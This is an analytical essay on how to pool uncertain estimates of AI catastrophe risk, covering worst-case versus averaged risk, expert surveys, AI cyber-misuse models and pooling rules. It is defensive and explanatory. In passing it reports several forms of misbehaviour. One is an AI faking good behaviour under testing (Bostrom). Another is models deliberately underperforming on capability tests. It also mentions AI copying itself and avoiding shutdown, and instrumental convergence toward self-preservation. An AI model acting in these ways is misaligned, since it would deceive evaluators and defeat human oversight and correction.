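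Righi and Targino compare the same quantities for uncertain payoffs. They keep the risk measure fixed and consider payoffs near the original, giving more weight to closer ones. They prove that the average of the risks is at most the risk of the averaged distribution for any risk measure that is concave in distributions, such as expected shortfall. Averaging the payoffs' quantiles instead of their probabilities gives a distribution whose risk is exactly the average of the risks.

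In the numerical example, the original payoff has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its expected shortfall over the worst 5% of cases is about 2.06. The alternatives are other normal distributions whose mean and standard deviation lie within a distance r of the original pair. Apart from simulation noise at very small r, the original figure is the lowest, followed by the average of the risks, the risk of the mixture and the worst case. The worst case is about 2.06 + 2.29r, so it reaches 6.65 at r = 2, while the average of the risks levels off. With a more spread-out prior, that average rises faster and settles at a different value.

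This ordering does not always hold, because its last step fails for the mixture of A and B. Results about uncertain payoffs apply to disputes about the probability of a catastrophe only when an analyst can describe both as a set of loss distributions.

### How a small weight can dominate an average

A model with a weight of one in a million can add at most one in a million to the averaged probability of catastrophe, because no probability exceeds 1. But it can add any amount to the averaged expected loss if its own expected loss is large enough.

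When the worst-case expected loss is infinite, a prior can match it while spreading its weight over every model. For example, in an infinite list of models, model n could have a weight of 1/2ⁿ and an expected loss of 4ⁿ. Each expected loss is finite, but they grow without limit, so the worst case is infinite. The average is infinite too, because model n adds 2ⁿ to it. The earlier argument that a prior can match the worst case only by putting all its weight on the worst models assumed that the worst case was finite.

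Cutting the list short makes the average and the worst case finite, but both then depend on where the list stops. If it stops at model 10 and the weights are rescaled to sum to one, the average is 2,048 and the worst case is about 1 million. If it stops at model 20, the average is about 2.1 million and the worst case is about 1.1 trillion. Model 20 accounts for half of that average, although its weight is only about one in a million.

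The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) made an argument of this kind in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Let y, the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, be normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². People value an extra unit of consumption more when they have less, so an extra unit of future consumption is worth exp(−ηy), where η measures aversion to risk. If μ and σ² are known, the expected value of that unit is exp(−ημ + η²σ²/2), which is finite.

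In practice, analysts estimate σ² from limited data. The posterior weight on high variances then falls only as a power of σ², while the expected value rises exponentially, so the average over all variances is infinite. More data reduce the weight on high variances, but no finite amount makes the average finite. Weitzman roughly estimated from the climate literature that a doubling of greenhouse gases had about a 1% chance of eventually causing more than 20°C of warming, and he argued that such possibilities could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis.

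The main objections are about the value of consumption rather than the climate. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), William Nordhaus pointed out that the result requires both a heavy-tailed distribution and that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of total ruin. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck showed that if this value has an upper limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a heavy-tailed one. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange objected that an infinite value for the first extra unit does not imply that society should spend without limit, since the value becomes finite once some consumption is guaranteed.

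Weitzman accepted that the analysis needs a limit, and proposed one based on how much people would pay to reduce the chance of extinction. The answer then depends heavily on that limit, much as the average of the endless list depends on where it is cut off. An analyst who averages expected losses from AI has the same problem if the losses have no agreed maximum, but averaging only probabilities of catastrophe avoids it.

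### When the argument itself may be wrong

Small weights can also matter for probabilities when the leading model gives a very low one. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the calculation in *Probing the Improbable*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose an argument implies a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, but has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. Averaging over both cases gives (0.999 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.001 × 0.01), or about one in 100,000, almost all of it from the second term. This is 10,000 times the argument's own figure and a thousandth of the 1% that a worst-case analyst would report.

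Refining the argument barely changes the total risk. If better calculations reduced the argument's risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would fall by about 0.01%. Adding a second argument that fails independently would reduce the total much more. If each argument had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be one in a million, and the total would fall to about 1.1 in 100 million. But two arguments that share an assumption can fail together. If the second were wrong in a tenth of the cases where the first was wrong, the total would be about one in a million.

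The chance of an error is hard to estimate, but errors do happen. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, largely because they had treated one isotope of lithium as inert. The probability of catastrophe if there is an error is even harder to estimate, since a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion.

The correction is smaller for the AI forecasts in this report because they are much higher than one in a billion. Suppose the argument behind the 0.1% forecast has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 5% if it is wrong. The total risk is then 0.59%, about six times the original forecast. For the 25% forecast, the same two assumptions give 23%, so the formula can also lower an estimate.

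### How the 2025 AI risk models work

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to estimate harm from AI when there is little data on past harm. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent a wider area of risk.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
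3. Estimate these factors for a world without useful AI.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to indicate what an AI system can do.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. One scenario is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. An attacker must get into the network, run malicious code, gain higher privileges, spread to other machines, copy files out and encrypt what is left, among other steps. The attack fails if any step fails. Without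 AI, the best estimates of the chance of success are 65% for spreading through the network and 80% for the final encryption.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. With 10 criminal groups each making 200 attempts a year, and about $0.8 million in damage per success, the expected loss is about $102 million a year.

The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to help estimate the effect of AI on this scenario, and nine took part. For each factor and level of AI ability, the experts each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. Because one round required 50 such sets of answers from each expert, the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. These were five instances of the AI model Claude Sonnet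 4.5, each with a different professional background given in its instructions.

The simulation turns each expert's answers into probability distributions. In each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. The results across runs form a mixture that weights the experts equally, and its mean is a prior-averaged estimate of expected loss.

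The inputs range widely, as the simulated experts' answers for the ransomware scenario show. The figures are for attackers with the best AI available in October 2025.

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting into the network | 18% | 66% | 93% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 10% | 61% | 92% |
| Number of criminal groups | 3.7 | 12.0 | 57.8 |
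| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million |

The expected loss depends heavily on the number of groups. With the other factors at their values without AI, it would be $38 million a year for 3.7 groups and $592 million a year for 57.8 groups.

Human experts disagreed even more. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The choice of whose opinions to average can therefore matter more than any later step in the analysis.

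The mean of the human experts' distribution also exceeded more than three-quarters of the simulated values. A few very high estimates can have this effect. If eight experts expect AI to double the risk and a ninth expects it to multiply the risk by 100, the average multiplier is 12.9, which is far from every expert's estimate. Without the ninth expert, the average is 2.

Narrowing an expert's range can lower the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution with mean (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. If m is 10, a range from 0 to 100 gives a mean of 23.3, and a range from 5 to 15 gives a mean of 10. In two of the nine scenarios, the best AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the expected loss. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to simulated experts who thought AI tools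 would hinder attackers, and partly to simulated experts whose ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI.

They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and regard comparisons between scenarios as more useful. The ranges above support that advice.

### Which uncertainty the simulation averages

The simulation's output is a distribution of *expected* annual loss, not of annual loss. Murray and colleagues draw one value for each factor and calculate the expected loss directly from those values, so the spread comes only from uncertainty about the factors. Suppose everyone knew that a $10 billion attack had a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss would be $100 million and the output would have no spread, although the actual loss would be either zero or $10 billion. Supporting a statement such as "there is a 5% chance of losing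 more than $1 billion this year" would require a second loop to simulate chance, which Murray and colleagues mention as an extension but leave out for simplicity.

The researchers also fix the structure of each scenario before the simulation starts. Their two papers describe the main choices.

| Source of uncertainty | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The value of a factor | Drawn from an expert's distribution |
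| Which expert is right | Equal weight on each |
| Routes to harm outside the chosen steps | Probability of zero |
| More attackers joining in when attacks succeed more often | Left out |
| Tests that understate what an AI system can do | Assumed not to occur |
| Rare attacks with extreme damage | Included only if experts allow for them when they estimate the mean |
| Entirely new kinds of attack | Left out |

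Only the first two rows show averages over competing possibilities. In the other rows, the researchers give one possibility all the weight or rely on experts to allow for the rest. This is parameter uncertainty within a chosen structure, not structural uncertainty about which steps, routes and connections belong in the model.

Setting the probability of other routes to zero can greatly understate the risk. Risk analysts usually account for such routes with a *leak term*, the probability that the harm occurs in some way the model omits. If attackers in the ransomware scenario had an independent 5% chance of succeeding by another route, their total chance of success would be 1 − (1 − 0.064)(1 − 0.05), or 11.1%. The expected loss without AI would rise from $102 million to about $177 million. For a scenario with a modelled probability of one in a million, the same leak term would account for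 almost all of the risk, as in the formula for a flawed argument.

Misleading tests would affect every scenario at once. An AI system may score below its ability because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect that, if they included this possibility, its estimated probability would influence the results more than any other parameter. For example, if there were a 10% chance that the true expected loss is ten times an estimate of $100 million, the average would rise to $190 million and the worst case would be $1 billion.

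Expert review can find errors in the parameters. In one experiment, researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the supporting reasons, and the expert objected to all three. The experiment involved one reviewer and did not alter the list of steps, so it is weak evidence that a reviewer would notice a missing route.

Dividing a risk model into smaller steps does not necessarily help either. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with benchmarks, but they commit the analyst to particular attack routes. An expert asked about a specific technique, rather than whether a state could get into a network by any means, cannot allow for methods that nobody has listed. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate small steps, so their combined answers may not describe any realistic attack.

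Murray and colleagues consider tools that keep a range of probabilities instead of averaging them. They say these tools represent uncertainty cleanly but can require too much computation, so they chose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a probability attached to each link. This is a practical reason to average, and it leaves open whether an average is the right figure for a decision about a catastrophe.

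### Structure and parameters in models of loss of control

Models of AI systems escaping human control are based on even less data. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement about Artificial Superintelligence* (Seth Baum, Anthony Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy, 2017) uses one called ASI-PATH to study a dispute between two experts. ASI-PATH is a fault tree, a diagram that traces a catastrophe back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Here, the catastrophe comes from an AI system far more intelligent than humans.

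The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned that such a system could behave well under testing and reveal unsafe goals only when it was too powerful to stop. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is less worried, partly because he thinks faking human values would be harder for an AI system than acquiring them. Placing both views on the same tree turns much of their dispute into a disagreement about how likely particular events are. Analysts can then see which events matter most and where research might bring the two sides closer.

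An analyst who averages experts' estimates must decide whether to average their overall risks or their answers at each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe requires two failures, and that one expert gives each an 80% chance while another gives each a 10% chance. The experts' overall risks are 64% and 1%, which average to 32.5%. If the analyst instead averages their answers at each step, each failure gets a 45% chance and the overall risk is 20.25%. The second method assumes that an expert who is right about one step is no more likely to be right about the other. The cyber simulation avoids this assumption by taking all the factors in a run from the same expert.

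Both experts' views also have to fit the shared tree. If one expects a catastrophe through events the tree leaves out, no probabilities on its branches can express that view.

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) has a simpler structure, in which catastrophe requires six conditions to hold. These include advanced AI systems becoming feasible by 2070, people having strong incentives to build them, and aligned systems being much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones. Carlsmith initially gave the six conditions probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each conditional on the earlier ones. Their product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

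*"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer using the name Froolow, replaced single numbers in Carlsmith's model with distributions based on a survey. Most of the simulated worlds had a low risk, and a minority had a high one. Froolow argued that a single typical figure hides this split, and that we probably live in one of the safer worlds.

In a simplified version, each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 80%, independently of the others. The average probability of each step is 50%, so the average risk is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The median risk is only 0.41%, and the highest possible risk, with all six steps at 80%, is 26%. About two-thirds of the average comes from the 11% of cases in which at least five steps are at 80%. Uncertainty about the steps therefore lowers the median but not the average, and a decision based on expected loss would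 use the average.

Critics replied that the essay's result comes from its conjunctive structure, in which every step must happen for a catastrophe to occur. Multiplying several uncertain probabilities produces many small numbers whatever the subject. The average risk also depends on whether the steps' probabilities vary together. If all six are 20% in half of the cases and 80% in the other half, each still averages 50%, but the average risk is 13.1%, compared with 1.6% if they varied independently.

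The conclusion reverses if survival requires many things to go right, as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued. If survival requires six successes, each with the same independent 20% or 80% probabilities as before, the average chance of survival is 1.6% and the average risk is 98.4%.

| Structure | Lowest risk | Average risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs six failures | 0.006% | 1.6% | 26.2% |
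| Survival needs six successes | 73.8% | 98.4% | 99.99% |

The two ranges do not overlap, so a simulation that varies only the step probabilities cannot move the result from one row to the other. An analyst can include both structures by giving each a weight. Equal weights give an average risk of 50%. With 90% of the weight on the first structure and 10% on the second, the average is 11.25%, seven-eighths of which comes from the second structure. Better estimates of the six steps in the first structure could then change the average very little, while lowering the weight on the second from 10% to 5% would nearly halve it.

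## What surveys of experts show, and what pooling does to their answers

To judge how much weight a pessimistic model of AI deserves, analysts usually ask experts. The experts' answers can differ by a factor of hundreds, so a panel's overall estimate depends heavily on who is on the panel and how the analyst combines their answers.

### How far experts differ

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly collects forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Respondents answered separately for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best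 humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the median expert's answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who held these median views and gave rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70% would put the averaged risk by 2100 at 4.4%. Another expert with the same median views would reach a different total if they gave rapid progress a different probability.

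The same survey included a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median member of the public 35%, and the median superforecaster 70%. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting tournaments.)

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. According to the notes beside MIT FutureTech's online chart of the results, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 risks. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within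 five years.

The panel's average estimate puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average is 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes uncertainty about the average, so it is much narrower than the range of individual opinions. Even with practical safeguards, the average stays above 5% for every risk. The risks overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters more than once.

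A 21.5% chance within five years need not contradict LEAP's 1% by 2030, because the questions and the summary statistics differ. LEAP's threshold is ten per cent of humanity, about 800 million people, while a financial loss with no deaths can meet the Delphi threshold. Saeri and colleagues report averages, and LEAP reports medians, which a few very high answers hardly affect.

Earlier studies found a wide gap between AI experts and superforecasters. In the institute's 2022 tournament (results published in 2023), participants worked in teams for months and gave written reasons for their forecasts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median forecasts for AI risk by 2100.

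| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 3% | 0.38% |

These medians come from about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters, and they don't show how widely answers varied within each group. The middle half of the experts' answers on extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

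The forecasts of 0.1% and 25% come from a follow-up study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran in April and May 2023 and reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Individual sceptics' estimates ranged from one in a billion to 3%, and those of concerned participants from 4% to 65%. The researchers chose the two groups because the groups disagreed, so the gap between them does not show how opinion divides among experts in general.

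### Different models or different weights?

Two people who share the same models and differ only in their weights will agree once they learn which model is right. Conditional forecasts offer a rough test of whether a disagreement is of this kind. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the world as much, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times as high after it.

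Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. Sceptics expected that physical tasks would remain hard for AI, that people would keep it under control, and that killing everyone would be very difficult. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

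This suggests that the groups have different models of what powerful AI would do. But an analyst can always redescribe such a dispute as one about the weights on shared models by making the models more detailed. For example, both groups might agree that extinction is likely if AI systems seek power, can kill everyone and meet no effective resistance, and disagree only about how likely that combination is. In the extreme, any forecast can be written as a mixture of two models, one in which the catastrophe is certain and one in which it is impossible. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the experts can agree on models that evidence could tell apart.

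Part of the dispute is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups gave much closer probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being.

Ignorance of the arguments could also explain low estimates. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field found that the least concerned of 111 AI experts knew the least about safety research. Of all the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. But only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and people who already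 worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The sceptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could summarise the other side's case well, but their median estimate rose only from 0.1% to 0.12%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses Robert Aumann's theorem that rational Bayesians with the same prior cannot disagree if their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. People who still disagree after months of discussion must therefore fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and different priors are a plausible explanation. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group also gave more weight to long theoretical arguments.

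### What debating specific questions changed

The 2023 participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts the most. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, made quick forecasts on 33 of them and studied four in depth.

The crux expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would shrink the expected gap for a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. If the group found these abilities, the gap would widen, with the sceptic in this pair putting the risk at 0.22% and the concerned participant at 30.5%. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where the group doesn't find them, which would make the concerned participant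 less worried.

The sceptics could hardly have expected a bigger change in their views. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of moving to 1%, because that alone would raise the average of their possible future forecasts above 0.1%, and that average should equal their current forecast. The median sceptic would have moved to 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities, but saw only a 1% chance that it would find them.

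The answers to some questions would push the groups further apart. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their forecasts. For each group, the most informative question was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. An analyst who wants to weight experts by credibility therefore can't expect the two groups to agree on the weights.

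By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts cited the response of governments and the public to AI. People in other fields also rarely report a simple change of mind after such exercises. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of survey participants said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

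### Three ways to combine 0.1% and 25%

The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic mean of the forecasts. With equal weights, it gives 12.55%, as before.

The *geometric mean of odds* starts by converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). For 0.1% and 25%, the odds are 0.001001 and 0.3333. The square root of their product is 0.01827, and converting this back gives 0.01827/1.01827, or 1.79%. With weights w_i that sum to one, the general formula is

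pooled odds = ∏ [p_i/(1 − p_i)]^(w_i).

For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as the *logarithmic pool*, which averages the logarithms of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to one. The *maximum* takes the highest forecast, 25%.

| Rule | Forecasts of 0.1% and 25% | Forecasts of one in a billion and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 12.55% | 12.50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.79% | 0.0018% |
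| Maximum | 25% | 25% |

The lowest forecast among the sceptics was one in a billion. Replacing their median with this forecast hardly changes the linear pool but lowers the geometric mean about a thousandfold. A single forecast of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, unless another forecaster was certain of catastrophe.

The probability under a mixture of the experts' models is a weighted arithmetic mean of their probabilities, so only the linear pool gives it. A mixture can still give 1.79% if the concerned group has 6.8% of the weight, but those weights would not match the geometric mean of odds on other questions. For example, the same two groups put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 at 1% and 32%. The geometric mean of odds is then 6.4%, which a mixture matches only if the concerned group has 17.6% of the weight, so no single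 prior over the two models gives both answers.

The geometric mean can also depend on whether the analyst splits the catastrophe by cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sceptical model gives a 0.09% chance of catastrophe from misuse of AI and 0.01% from loss of control, while the pessimistic model gives 5% and 20%. The totals are still 0.1% and 25%. If the analyst applies the logarithmic pool to three outcomes (misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe) and adds up the first two, the risk is 1.28% instead of 1.79%. The linear pool gives 12.55% either way.

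### Which rule suits which kind of disagreement

The linear pool suits experts who hold rival models, one of which may be right. Even a very confident optimist cannot cancel the pessimistic model's contribution to the pooled estimate.

The geometric mean suits experts who make random errors in estimating the same probability. If each is as likely to double the true odds as to halve them, the errors tend to cancel when the analyst averages the logarithms of their odds. Random error is a poor description of the two groups' dispute, because there is evidence that they have different views of how powerful AI would behave.

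Lohn favours the logarithmic pool for experts who have reviewed the same evidence, partly because of its *external Bayesianity*. This usually means that an analyst gets the same answer whether they pool the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the new evidence is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The geometric mean rises from 1.79% to 15.4% in either order. The linear pool gives 58.9% if the analyst pools first, and 39.0% if they update first and keep the weights equal.

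The linear pool's inconsistency disappears if the analyst also updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as they would any prior over models. The pessimistic model's weight then rises from 50% to 76%, and the average of the updated forecasts becomes 58.9%. Keeping the weights fixed makes sense only if they stand for something other than the probability that each expert's model is right.

Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence for pooling odds. Satopää and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, found that on geopolitical questions, averaging log odds and then moving the result further from 50% was more accurate than a plain average of probabilities. The extra step makes sense when forecasters have different information, because together they know more than any one of them. But doubling the average log odds would turn 1.79% into 0.03%,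 which is below both original forecasts. The method's success on questions about elections and treaties is not enough to justify adjusting a catastrophe estimate this way.

This evidence probably doesn't carry over to AI catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues note that questions in one major comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters stayed open for an average of 214 days. About 50 independent catastrophes, each with forecasts of 0.1% and 25%, would usually be enough to tell whether a pooled estimate of 12.55% or 1.79% was closer to the true frequency, but we don't have even one.

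Some forecasts of AI milestones have been tested. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. The superforecasters' larger error is some reason to give their forecasts less weight on the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to do so on whether powerful AI would kill people.

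The maximum is a safe upper limit if at least one expert's estimate is at least as high as the true risk. But it is prone to a version of the *winner's curse*, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated the prize. Suppose the true risk is 5% and each expert's log odds contain an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Asking more experts would then raise the worst-case estimate, typically from around 20% in a panel of ten to 39% in a panel of 100 and 57% in a panel of 1,000.

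### The panel decides the maximum

A single respondent can determine the maximum. If 99 experts put the risk at 1% and one puts it at 99.99%, the median is 1%, the geometric mean of odds is 1.15%, the linear pool is 1.99% and the maximum is 99.99%. Field cites real estimates at both extremes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Adding Yampolskiy to a panel could therefore change its worst-case estimate more than any new evidence about AI would.

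A 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power shows how much the choice of summary matters in a real panel. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives figures for the 1,321 people who answered.

| Summary of the researchers' answers | Figure |
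|---|---|
| Median | 5% |
| Linear pool with equal weights | 16.2% |
| Top of the middle 90% of answers | 70% |
| Maximum | 100% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Undefined |

The geometric mean is undefined because some answers were 0% and some were 100%. An analyst can replace these answers with less extreme numbers, but the result then depends on the replacements. About 5% of the answers were at or near zero. Treating them as one in a million rather than one in a thousand would lower the pooled odds by roughly 29%.

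A *credibility threshold*, such as ignoring every model with less than 5% of the weight, could stop one respondent from setting the worst case. But if 100 experts have equal weights, each has only 1%, and the threshold excludes them all. The analyst therefore has to group similar views first, and the choice of groups can determine whether an alarming view passes the threshold.

*Trimming* removes a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers. In the 2023 survey, removing 5% at each end lowers the maximum from 100% to 70%. Trimming limits the effect of jokes, typing errors and lone extremists, but it also removes extreme answers that have good reasons behind them, such as those of a small group of experts who had noticed a danger that everyone else had missed.

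An analyst can also report the worst case over *nested sets*, each larger than the one before. For the researchers, the highest answer is 70% within the middle 90% of the panel and 100% within the whole panel. For AI experts in the 2022 tournament, the highest answer for extinction by 2100 is 12% within the middle half. Comparing the sets shows how much the worst case depends on a few people, but not which set a regulator should use.

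None of these methods corrects for who was on the panel. The 25% forecast is itself a median. A worst case over every participant in the 2023 study would have been 65% at the start and 55% at the end. The linear pool of all 22 people would have been 14.5% at the start and 12.1% at the end. The researchers chose to split the panel evenly between the groups, so the equal weights behind these averages don't measure how common or credible each view is.

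### A panel of language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 AI language models the 2023 survey's question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The choice of pooling rule matters much less when the spread is this narrow. Pooling 3.5% and 15.8% linearly gives 9.7%, and pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives 7.6%.

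The language models did not reach their answers independently, so their agreement does not settle the matter. They learned from overlapping collections of text, including published surveys of experts, and developers train them to respond in similar ways. Their explanations mentioned experts, researchers, forecasters or surveys in 18% of cases. If the errors of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 241 would be about as informative as averaging two independent forecasts.

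More expensive language models tended to give higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk treats price as a rough sign of ability and leaves open whether the higher estimates from more capable systems reflect information about their own dangers. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the ranges the systems gave. An analyst who added all 241 to a panel of human experts would mostly give extra weight to opinions people had already published.

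### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn suggests keeping the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and ignorance separate. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. For the die with one star and two blank sides showing, Belief in a star is 1/6 because one of the six sides has a star. Plausibility is 4/6 because two sides are blank. The gap of 3/6 represents ignorance about the three unseen sides.

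An expert can express this as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe and ignorance, which sum to one. Belief is C and Plausibility is 1 − N. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), so very different triplets can give the same probability.

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
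| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

An expert with the first triplet has no ignorance and sees three times as much evidence against a catastrophe as for it. An expert with the second has almost no evidence either way. The last two rows have the same Belief, although the probability is 25% in one and 0.1% in the other. The sceptical and concerned groups could therefore agree on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and disagree only about the evidence against it. We don't know whether this was the case, because nobody asked them for triplets.

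Combining the experts' forecasts still requires choosing a rule. Suppose the two forecasts contain no ignorance, so the triplets are [0.001, 0.999, 0] and [0.25, 0.75, 0]. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.999 × 0.75 = 0.74925. The remaining 0.2505 is conflict. *Yager's rule* treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.025% and a Plausibility of 25.1%. *Dempster's rule* removes the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.033%.

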